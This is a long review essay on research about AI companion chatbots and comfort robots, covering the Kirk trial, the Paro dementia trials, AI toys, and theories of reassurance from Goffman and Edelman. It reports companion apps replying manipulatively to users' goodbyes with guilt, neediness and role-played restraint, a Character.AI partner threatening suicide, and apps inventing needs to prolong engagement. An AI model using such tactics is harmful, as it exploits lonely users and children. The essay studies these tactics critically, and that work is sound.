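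Attachment, by contrast, increased. The main measure, how sad people felt when conversations ended, was 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Human friendships also become less exciting as attachment deepens, and Kirk and colleagues accept that this is healthy. They were more concerned because people's sense of being understood also declined, and declined faster with the friendly versions.

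These measures of wanting have limits. The researchers paid people to come back every day, so attendance isn't evidence that they wanted to, and the researchers had to rely mostly on people's own reports of their feelings and plans. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the rate was not significantly higher for friendly versions than for cool ones.

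The team also sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 45 per cent both rose, and for 23 per cent wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treats as a sign of dependency. If liking and wanting had changed independently, about 28 per cent of people would have shown this second pattern by chance, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cool one, one more showed the pattern. When friendly versions were combined with personal topics, it was one more for every 11.

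Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking had risen, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to about λ = 0.28. By this estimate, ordinary chatbots were approaching the level at which engagement and attachment peaked. But the trial tested only five values of λ on one model, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

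The month of friendly conversation produced no discernible benefit to emotional or social health. The difference between the friendly and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects over four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank as the weeks passed.

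Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues. People who had personal conversations with it over the month ended up no better off emotionally than those who talked to it once, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The loneliness trials that included groups without AI are better evidence of whether chatbots help at all.

### What apps say when users leave

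Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they close the app, which gives it a chance to reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three collections of chats, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They judged the reply to the goodbye manipulative in 59 per cent of cases on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The average for these five is 37.4 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 43. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

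They then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the tactics, and each person could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

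| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
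| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

A few other replies ignored the farewell. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Hinting at something left unsaid made people curious, while the cruder replies worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to object. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

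The most effective tactic kept people for only 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. Nobody has measured what happens when a person gets such replies every night for a year, but the experiment does show that the hook in Ruth's example is possible.

The risk to the company depends on the tactic. Neediness and restraint made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these. Customers' annoyance may therefore discourage companies from using neediness and restraint, but it gives them little reason to give up fear of missing out, the tactic that works best.

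De Freitas and colleagues do not establish what causes the replies. Developers may have written instructions that encourage them, or training may have produced them unintentionally. Several of the apps also host characters created by users, who may have made some of them possessive for the sake of melodrama.

### Trying to end an AI romance

Leaving an AI companion for good is harder than saying goodnight to it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of about 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

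Another woman's AI partner on Character.AI began to insult her and told her to change out of a dress she was wearing to a party. When she tried to break up, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the message frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure in a book. This was one participant's experience with one character, so it shows that the platform's safeguards could fail at a dangerous point, but not how often they do.

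In a second paper on the same 16 people, *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker report that seven had broken up with their companions and five went back. The reasons they gave for returning were mostly about their own lives. One was lonely without a boyfriend. Another had nobody to tell when she found something good to eat, and she compared being without her companion to taking drugs. Others stopped with little trouble once their exams were over or they were seeing more of their friends.

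So the app's obstruction explains only part of why people stay. Someone with few alternatives may return after careful thought, as Ruth might. The researchers recruited partly from online communities and among people who had posted about their AI relationships, so the five returns out of seven don't show how often users in general return.

### Needs, questions, memory and payment

Companions also keep people talking during ordinary conversation. One student told ChatGPT, which he treated as a girlfriend, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he ended up asking what was worrying it. Another participant had to swear every morning that she really loved her companion. Chen and Hiniker also found that companions ended nearly every turn with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural stopping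 point.

Users of companion products may have to pay at emotional moments. One woman said her AI boyfriend would block her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. Her account does not show that the company started quarrels to sell messages.

| Feature | What the studies document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Invented needs | Companions express worry, jealousy or dependence, and users respond with care | That such messages keep people using an app for months |
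| Follow-up questions | Companions ask them at the end of most turns | That people would leave sooner without them |
| Memory | Users say that remembered details make them feel cared for | That stored memories make it harder to leave |
| Paid intimacy | One user had to pay for more messages when a quarrel used up her free ones | That companies create conflict to increase sales |

Memory is the only one of these four features that Kirk and colleagues tested by random assignment. People easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their psychological health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Memory could matter more after two years than after four weeks, because a user who leaves would have to tell a new companion everything again.

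Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest other ways companions might keep people coming back. Human relationships often end when someone moves away or changes school, but neither event need end a relationship with a companion. A companion that seems anxious or helpless may also make its user feel protective. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Knox and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses for others to test. They also note that the developers of the chatbot XiaoIce openly optimised it for engagement.

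### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

People who use a companion depend on the company that runs it as well as on the program. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered, restricted or closed a companion. In 11 of them the companion disappeared. Companies did not give users adequate warning in 20 cases, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations.

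The researchers then analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after 19 of these events. They used software to detect language associated with distress, and accounted for trends in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and language about grief became more intense. Reactions tended to be worse when the change removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going.

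The sample probably exaggerates how distressing a typical change is. Do and colleagues included an event only if users had lost access completely or a negative reaction had already been documented. Upset people may also post more, which would change the average post even if nobody's health had changed.

In a separate study, De Freitas and others examined two updates by analysing 54,861 posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT, Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. Replika removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, and the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent. When OpenAI replaced its earlier ChatGPT model with the reportedly less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, the share rose from 20 to 33 per cent. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among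 posts expressing this kind of loss, 20 per cent of those about Replika and 15 per cent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

Such distress shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment was good for them, since people suffer when they give up smoking as well as when they lose a good friend. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can give people a sense of security. He thinks the risk is that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

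Protective measures can cause the same distress. Half of the 30 changes were made at least partly for safety or to satisfy regulators or other outside rules. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, amid legal pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some of the users who lost access were very upset. This distress is a reason to prevent strong attachments to unsafe products and to end existing ones with care, but it doesn't justify leaving the products unsafe.

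If a pending sale goes through, millions of people's Character.AI companions will belong to a firm those people did not choose. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced a winning bidder for its consumer platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts, that state regulators are objecting, and that a court hearing is due in December. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*,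 calls the buyer a "mystery company". Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the platform would keep running under owners committed to its safety standards.

### The companies' case and products that let people go

Companies can fairly reply that many of these features are part of any friendship. A good friend remembers what you said last week, asks how the exam went and is sorry when you leave. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their AI relationships had done them good overall. They described feeling understood, and some became more confident or less anxious. One man in low spirits felt better after his companion drew him out with questions, and a rule against follow-up questions could have prevented that.

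Companies also have commercial reasons for restraint, since clingy replies drive customers away. Some large providers let users choose between a warm and a businesslike tone. These points are a reasonable defence of warmth and curiosity in general, but they do little to justify a reply that ignores a user's goodbye, because she has already said she wants to leave.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. It also sold no premium extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, so it had less to gain from longer sessions. But it is only one app, and their audit did not measure whether its users were better off.

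It isn't clear that making companions colder would help. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 16 per cent of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. A companion can also say a friendly goodbye without keeping people in the conversation. In the experiment with Jessie, the neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, and on average they left within 16 seconds.

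There is less evidence about companions that encourage breaks or time with other people. When the Replika user with the exam said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, then added that she would always have it until then. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a companion that suggested breaks or urged them to see friends, so they cannot show whether such prompts work. Karpas reports that most American bills on chatbots require a different reminder, that the user is talking to a machine.

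Warning people before a relationship with an AI ends may help them. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people, particularly those who were strongly attached, felt less loss if they knew in advance that the interaction was about to stop. Toy makers have also designed gentler endings. Some versions of the Tamagotchi, the digital pet of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset many children. But Knox and colleagues point out that some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left home.

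## Robots that comfort older people and children

Tamagotchis held children's attention by needing to be fed. Some robots similarly comfort adults by giving them something to look after. The best studied is Paro, which looks like a baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata, a Japanese researcher, invented it for therapy with older people, particularly those with dementia.

### How a robot seal invites care

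Paro, a robotic seal, weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Its software responds to signals from five sensors by moving the tail and flippers, opening or closing the eyes, or making seal-like sounds (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*). Sharkey and Wood write in *The Paro seal robot* that it reacts to noise, stroking and hitting, detects when someone is holding it, and cries out for attention.

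If a woman strokes Paro's back, it might move its flippers and coo, which encourages her to continue. If she stops, it may cry and prompt her to start again. She gets comfort from the touch, from the response, and perhaps from feeling that she is comforting somebody else. Paro reacts in the same way whether or not she is ill, so she can't learn anything about her health from its cooing. But the cooing isn't presented as information about her health, and it is less likely than a chatbot's answer to persuade her that a symptom is harmless.

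A robot's body lets it comfort people who can no longer follow a conversation. Nyholm (2023) points out in *Social Robots and Society* that movement and physical presence also make people more inclined to treat a machine as a social partner. Other people in the room can see a robot and talk about it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually stays on one person's screen. But at an Australian care home described in *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), some residents found robot cats and dogs too heavy to hold, and one woman hurt her shoulder reaching out to pat hers.

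### The argument from delusion

The best-known case against such robots is Sparrow's (2002) *The March of the Robot Dogs*, which responded to some roboticists' suggestion that robot pets, such as Sony's robot dog AIBO, could keep lonely older people company. Sparrow called this goal misguided and unethical. He argued that a robot has no experiences, so it can't share one with its owner, be loyal to her or be glad she is home. She can get most of what a real pet would give her only if she believes, consciously or not, that the robot cares about her. That belief is false, and Sparrow thought people have a weak duty to see the world accurately. He concluded that designers do wrong if they intend people to form attachments based on this false belief, or could foresee that they will. He didn't object to giving an older relative a robot dog as entertainment, like a television.

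Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, took a view of people's interests similar to that of desire theorists. They argued that most people want to be loved and cared for, not merely to believe that they are, which is also why most would refuse Nozick's experience machine. In their view, deliberately deceiving someone about whether she is loved and cared for treats her as an object to be managed, even if the aim is to make her happy.

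The weakest premise is that the benefits depend on a false belief. Sparrow himself allowed that stroking a soft, warm robot might relax people, and that a robot pet could give its owner something to talk about with others. Neither benefit requires the owner to think that the robot loves her. Sharkey and Wood add that people coax and scold their cars without believing that cars are alive. Amanda Sharkey watched a man with dementia enjoy Paro's company and reminisce about his pets, though he also told it, "whoever made you was very clever".

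Sparrow anticipated that some people would say they love a robot while admitting that it is a machine. He wrote that if they really love it as they would a pet, they must subconsciously hold the mistaken belief. This makes the premise very hard to test, because any sign of affection can count as evidence of a hidden belief. Another possible explanation is that people respond to a robot seal as they do to fiction. A reader can cry over a death in a novel without believing, even subconsciously, that somebody has died.

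The comparison with fiction has limits. Publishers label novels as novels, but Sony advertised AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Readers also don't rely on a character for help. Pretending that a robot cares is fairly harmless until someone relies on it to act as if it does. In an example Nyholm retells, a care robot gives an older woman bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill. The company points to small print under which customers use the robot at their own risk.

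Other philosophers deny that calling a robot a friend is a mistake. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, reconstructs this position from work by Mark Coeckelbergh, John Danaher and others. Human friends also put on a performance, because they hide boredom and tell white lies, and nobody can look into a friend's mind to check. According to this argument, if we accept consistent friendly behaviour from people, we should accept it from robots.

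Coggins replies that people become friends when they stop performing. A gay man who usually passes as straight, for example, may tell someone the truth because he wants to be friends. A robot has no life to tell anyone about, and it may send its manufacturer whatever the user confides. A simpler objection is that a friend who hides his boredom usually still cares if you fall ill. Friendship doesn't require complete sincerity, as the performance argument shows, but it may still require some concern for the other person.

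The Sparrows are therefore probably right that a robot can't satisfy the wish to be cared for, but that doesn't mean the robot harms anyone. A woman who wants her son's love may also want a pleasant half-hour before supper, which a robot can provide. She loses something if she stops asking for her son because the robot seems to be enough, or if the staff stop sitting with her because she looks content. Sætra would still object to the deception itself. The philosopher Andreas Matthias took a middle position in 2015, arguing that a robot may mislead a patient under certain conditions, based on how the deception affects trust and autonomy.

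### People with dementia

Most of these arguments depend on the person being able to understand and remember what the robot is. Someone with dementia may call Paro a machine and two hours later worry that it is hungry. Sharkey and Wood report that European buyers must take training, where they are taught to present Paro as a "seal robot" and never as a real animal. This stops staff from lying, but a resident may still believe that Paro is alive.

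Consent works differently too. In their trial, Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from the next of kin of those who couldn't, and they asked for each resident's spoken agreement before every session. Spoken agreement shows that a resident is willing to hold the seal that afternoon, but not that she would have approved of the arrangement when she was well.

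Suppose Ruth, the widow with the AI companion, has severe dementia by 88 and believes that Paro, the robot seal, is alive. She always hated being fooled, which counts against giving it to her. But she smiles when it arrives, and she may no longer be able to form any wish about whether its affection is real. If she would otherwise spend that half-hour alone, she loses only the truth about the seal. Correcting her might upset her, and she might forget the correction by the next day. The case for letting her keep Paro is much weaker if it replaces a visitor.

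Even a robot that deceives nobody may seem demeaning. Sharkey and Wood compare Paro with doll therapy, in which people with dementia look after dolls. Some carers, relatives and other residents have found this practice patronising. Sharkey and Wood suspect that Paro seems less childish because today's older adults never had robot seals as toys, but say that researchers need to check this. For *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton introduced a humanoid robot to 11 older adults and nine family carers, many of whom were concerned that it might use patronising language.

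Sharkey and Wood also apply Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities to Paro. The robot seal could give a person with dementia more opportunities for play, attachment and contact with others. But if it is the only activity on offer, a neglected resident might play with it and feel humiliated. Counting the residents who accept the robot would not distinguish that resident from someone who chose it over a sing-along.

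People with more severe dementia, who raise the hardest questions about consent, may also benefit least from Paro. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis in which residents with milder dementia and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended Paro only for people with low to moderate agitation.

### What the trials found

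Moyle and colleagues ran the largest trial of Paro up to that time, with 415 residents of 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned whole facilities so that residents who weren't meant to have a seal wouldn't come across one. In nine facilities, residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off. The other nine continued with usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal and left, so the trial tested the robot without a person to encourage its use.

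Residents looked at the working Paro more than at the switched-off one (a medium-sized difference of 0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it slightly more (0.29). On video, Paro also slightly increased visible pleasure (0.20) and slightly reduced agitation (0.12) compared with usual care, but it was not significantly better than the switched-off seal on either measure. Care staff's ratings of residents' agitation over the previous two weeks did not differ significantly between the groups, though many staff left the forms incomplete.

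The pleasure also faded. Paro's advantage over usual care fell from 0.78 standard deviations in the first week to 0.35 by the tenth, and no benefit remained five weeks after the sessions ended. In weeks one and five, residents with Paro showed more anger than those in usual care, usually because the seal had interrupted them, other residents kept handling it, or somebody had taken it away. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when money is short. Koh and colleagues put the price of a Paro at about 8,000 Australian dollars.

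Results on loneliness look better. Robinson, Macdonald and colleagues (2013), in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, randomly assigned 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland to Paro sessions or to normal activities, which included bus trips, bingo and crafts. The hour-long sessions ran twice a week for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell more in the Paro group, but an activities organiser led the sessions and the residents took part together, so the trial doesn't show whether the robot would help someone using it alone.

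Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, studied people more like Ruth. They recruited 73 lonely older adults who lived alone in or near Tokyo, nearly all of them women, and gave half of them a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the control group, less than half the seven-point difference the trial was designed to detect. Human operators, working in shifts day and night, wrote the robot's replies. Participants valued this, and one 90-year-old woman said it felt similar to talking with a person.

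Murayama and Takase think the result probably applies to automated robots as well, but their trial can't show this, and other evidence is mixed. *Digital bridges to social connection* pooled two trials of robot pets and two of conversational robots, all compared with no treatment. The pets reduced loneliness by 1.17 standard deviations, with a very wide margin of error (0.11 to 2.24), while the conversational robots had almost no effect (0.08). But *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone in which loneliness and depression improved more among those with an AI care robot.

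| Trial | Robot | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyle and colleagues, 415 residents | Paro, used alone | Switched-off Paro, or usual care | More attention than the switched-off seal, but no significant advantage in mood or agitation |
| Robinson and colleagues, 40 residents | Paro, in a led group | Normal activities | Loneliness fell more |
| Murayama and Takase, 73 people at home | Talking robot with human operators | No robot | Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more |

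Much cheaper robot pets may do about as well as Paro. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (2022), Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues gave a mechanical cat and dog to each of four homes in Cornwall, England, while four other homes carried on as usual. Koh and colleagues report that the pets cost about 250 to 300 Australian dollars each and that psychiatric and behavioural symptoms improved in the homes that had them.

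In the most recent overview, *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) found 34 randomised studies with 2,476 participants, including older people and children. They pooled results for seven outcomes, and only psychiatric and behavioural symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.84). This result usually lost significance when they left out a single study. For every outcome, their estimate of what might happen in a new setting ranged from harm to benefit. They advise against routine use for now and recommend that robots add to human care, with a person present to help. The seven outcomes did not include loneliness or contact with other people, which much of the ethical argument is about.

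### Do robots replace people?

The Sparrows' other argument is about money, and it would hold even if no robot deceived anyone. The people who wash a frail older person, bring her meals or clean her room are often the only ones she regularly talks to. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, so managers under pressure to save would use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended, and residents would have less human contact. On this argument, a robot vacuum cleaner could do more harm than a robot seal, because it replaces a cleaner who stops to chat.

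In most trials, people socialised more, not less, while a robot was in the room. Robinson and colleagues observed more residents joining in conversation about Paro than about the facility's dog. Sharkey and Wood cite a study by Kidd, Taggart and Turkle of 23 residents in two nursing homes, in which people socialised more around a working Paro than around a switched-off one or none. Sharkey and Wood also note that Paro's inventor or his colleagues carried out several of the earlier studies.

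Koh and colleagues found that robot pets helped staff start conversations. One activities worker said that residents who wouldn't normally let her into their rooms did so when she brought a robot cat or dog. Staff were free to leave residents alone with the pets but stayed for every session, so residents had human company too. The study was small, and only five residents, one relative and two staff gave interviews.

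Murayama and Takase measured contact outside the sessions. Participants met or telephoned friends and relatives about 37 times a month before the trial, and the robot made almost no difference. A change of more than about eight contacts a month in either direction would fall outside the margin of error. This is evidence that the robot did not replace a large share of human contact over four weeks. It also suggests that people felt less lonely without seeing or phoning others more often, although some exchanged messages with their families through the robot.

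None of these results tests the Sparrows' prediction about what managers do after buying robots. To test it, researchers would have to compare staffing levels, visits and minutes of conversation in homes with and without robots over several years. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites research suggesting that robots for housework or video calls may reduce family visits, and other research suggesting that companion robots may ease loneliness.

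Cheap robots make the financial pressure easier to see. If an hour of a carer's time costs 40 Australian dollars (an invented figure), a 300-dollar robot cat costs as much as seven and a half hours of care. A manager could buy one to fill the gaps when staff are busy, which is how Moyle and colleagues think Paro should be used. The manager could also let those gaps get longer, because a resident with a robot cat on her lap complains less. But so far, many homes seem to use their robots too little to replace staff. Koh and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which pet robots ended up in storage, and a worker in their own study remembered a robot seal being put away in a cupboard.

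The Sparrows proposed asking older people. A representative group would hear from roboticists and their critics, discuss the options at length, and then vote. The options would have to include shorter visits from a human carer and more public spending on care, not just a robot or nobody. Most of the trials leave out these alternatives too. They compare a robot with usual care or with no robot, so they can show that a robot is better than those, but not that it is the best use of the money.

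### Whose worry is relieved

A comforting robot can relieve the resident, her family and the institution at the same time. One daughter told Koh and colleagues that her mother had spent years mostly in her room, but began joining others in the common areas after she took to a robot dog, and had kept doing so for months. "She never thought about this place as a home, till the dog came along," the daughter said. The daughter was relieved because part of her mother's life had improved. A photograph of her mother holding a robot would, on its own, have given her much less reason to feel relieved.

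Institutions also benefit when residents are calmer. Paro is marketed as reducing stress for carers as well as patients, and Sharkey and Wood mention a study that found less burnout among six nursing staff. If a robot lets staff reduce a sedative, the resident benefits too. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* reviewed the claim that such devices help both sides and found two studies in which Paro reduced the need for psychiatric medication.

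It is less clear who benefits when a resident moves less. Koh and colleagues describe a woman who walked around the facility without stopping until she sat down with a robot pet and, a few times, fell asleep. She may have been exhausted and glad of the rest. According to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, another report by Moyle's team found greater reductions in step counts by day and by night. Walking less at night probably means better sleep, but walking less by day could also weaken a resident's legs.

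Agitation can be a sign of pain, boredom or a need for the toilet. Moyle and colleagues suggest that Paro may have failed to reduce staff-rated agitation because some of it came from needs that a robot can't meet. If a robot did calm a resident who was in pain, staff would lose a warning sign. They can reduce this risk by checking for a cause before they bring out the robot.

### AI toys for young children

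Children have always talked to dolls and bears, and this rarely worries anyone. In 2002, Sparrow considered My Real Baby, an early electronic doll made by Hasbro and the robot company iRobot. It had 15 "emotional states" and changed its behaviour according to how a child treated it. Sparrow thought that making a doll interactive raised no new ethical issues in itself, but he wanted to know how the doll would shape a child's fantasies, and how this would affect her, before anyone embraced it.

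Language models make his question more pressing. A child playing with an ordinary bear makes up both sides of the conversation, but a company's model supplies an AI toy's side, and neither the parent nor the company knows in advance what the toy will say. *Trouble in Toyland*, a November 2025 report by the American consumer group PIRG, describes tests of several such toys. Some discussed sexual topics in depth or told the user where to find matches or knives. OpenAI suspended the maker of one of them, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model.

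Better filters could prevent most answers of that kind. PIRG also found that some toys acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave. This is harder to dismiss as a malfunction, because companion apps for adults do the same. An adult may get irritated and close the app, but a four-year-old may think she has hurt her friend's feelings. PIRG recorded only what the toys said to adult testers, so its tests don't show how living with the toys affects children.

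Some robots for children have a clearer purpose, such as helping autistic children practise social skills or distracting children during frightening medical procedures. Kim and Jeon reviewed trials of both kinds and found a positive but very uncertain pooled effect on social skills (0.45 standard deviations, interval −0.52 to 1.42). A robot that keeps a child company through a blood test is unlikely to take the place of people, since the procedure is short and adults are present.

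An AI toy could comfort a child in a way that keeps her parents from learning what is wrong. Suppose a five-year-old wakes at night and tells her teddy bear that she is scared. An ordinary bear doesn't answer, so she may hug it and go back to sleep, or call her father. An AI bear can tell her that everything is fine. This helps if she is scared of a monster, but if her ear hurts or an older child is hitting her at school, her father needs to know. A toy that encouraged her to tell him would comfort her less quickly, and her parents might well give it a worse review.

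## Reassurance in place of political or institutional change

Critics of reassuring technology argue that comfort can keep people from pressing justified demands, leaving them calmer about a problem that somebody could have fixed. If an AI bear soothes a child with an earache, her father may never learn that her ear hurts. Organisations can also benefit when people don't complain. A customer who feels heard may drop a claim for a refund, and a care home whose residents seem content has less reason to hire another carer. Sociologists and political scientists developed most of this argument long before chatbots, by studying swindlers, complaint departments and electricity regulators.

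### Cooling the mark out

In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman described the last step of a confidence trick. Swindlers persuade a victim, the "mark", to bet on something he thinks they have fixed in his favour. They let him win a little, encourage him to bet more, and then stage an accident in which he loses everything. An angry mark might go to the police, so one of the swindlers, the "cooler", sometimes stays behind to console him. The cooler helps the mark see his loss in a way that lets him go home quietly. He can restore the mark's belief that he is shrewd without returning his money.

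Goffman found that restaurant hostesses and complaint departments do the same job for customers, and managers do it for employees who have missed a promotion. A shop can't leave town as a gang can, so it has to pacify the people it disappoints. One method is to listen patiently, because "the full expression of a complaint is likely to weaken it". Another is to stall until the customer has got used to the loss. A business can also offer a second chance or pay compensation, which at least gives the customer something back.

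Consolation works against people, in Goffman's sense, only when they could have got a remedy. A dying person consoled by a doctor or priest can't be cured, and a student who has fairly failed an exam has no claim to a pass. Goffman observed that associations defending minorities sometimes encouraged a member to make a formal complaint instead of accepting consolation, because a test case could help the whole group.

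Goffman also thought that cooling is unpleasant work, since few people can ignore suffering in front of them. He was writing about people, but automation could remove this discomfort. A hostess who hears nine complaints about cold soup in an evening may feel bad enough to confront the kitchen, whereas a chatbot can apologise ten thousand times without feeling anything. But a chatbot can also record and count every complaint, which a tired hostess may not do. Its effect therefore depends largely on whether anyone at the company reads the count.

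### Symbolic reassurance

Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, asked why large groups stay quiet while policies go against them. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he studied quiescence rather than "apathy" because nobody can observe a state of mind. People may be quiescent because they don't care, because they see no hope of change, or because a policy has satisfied them. Edelman distinguished people's interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from their interest in symbols that reassure them a threat is under control. A policy can satisfy the interest in symbols without providing any resources.

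Edelman developed the idea in his 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes at length. Small, organised groups have precise information and pursue specific material benefits. The wider public is unorganised, has vaguer information, and responds to signs that somebody is dealing with a danger. A law against monopolies can therefore reassure the public while lenient enforcement satisfies the industry. Edelman argued that this reassurance lets organised groups take more than they could without the law, which would mean that a weak regulator can be worse than none.

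His later paper, *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), gives the example of energy bills. If private gas and electricity companies raised their prices every year or two without supervision, Edelman expected mass protests and demands for public ownership. When a public commission approves the same increases, few people protest. Consumers can't easily tell what they would have paid without the commission, and he thought this uncertainty, together with anxiety about prices, makes them eager to believe the commission is protecting them. Officials don't have to lie for this to happen, because they want reassurance too, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

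The theory can become impossible to disprove. Econlib applied it to Elizabeth Warren, who was then helping to set up an American agency to protect borrowers, and predicted that her presence would placate the public while banks kept the real benefits. A reader asked why the financial industry was fighting her if she was only a symbol. Another suggested that the industry might only be pretending to fight. If the theory can explain both support and opposition, nothing the banks did could count against it. Checking whether fees and prices changed is more useful. Edelman's claim about energy bills can be checked this way, since he cited economists' findings that utility laws usually did little to hold prices down.

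He also accepted that people are realistic about what they can see for themselves. Residents who want a traffic light know whether they have one, and an older woman living alone knows whether anybody visited her this week. Voters and distant relatives are more likely to accept a symbol in her case, as they may see only the council's announcement that it is using new technology to fight loneliness.

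### Power over what people want

In Edelman's examples, symbols soothed people who were already worried. Steven Lukes was interested in cases where nobody complains. In *Power* (1974, second edition 2005), he distinguished three views of power. In the simplest, power belongs to whoever wins open disagreements, such as a vote on care spending. A broader view adds the ability to keep an issue off the agenda, so that residents grumble about staffing but the council never debates it. Lukes's own view adds the ability to shape people's wants so that they have no grievance. He called preventing conflict "the most effective and insidious use of power". Institutions and habits can have this effect without anyone intending it.

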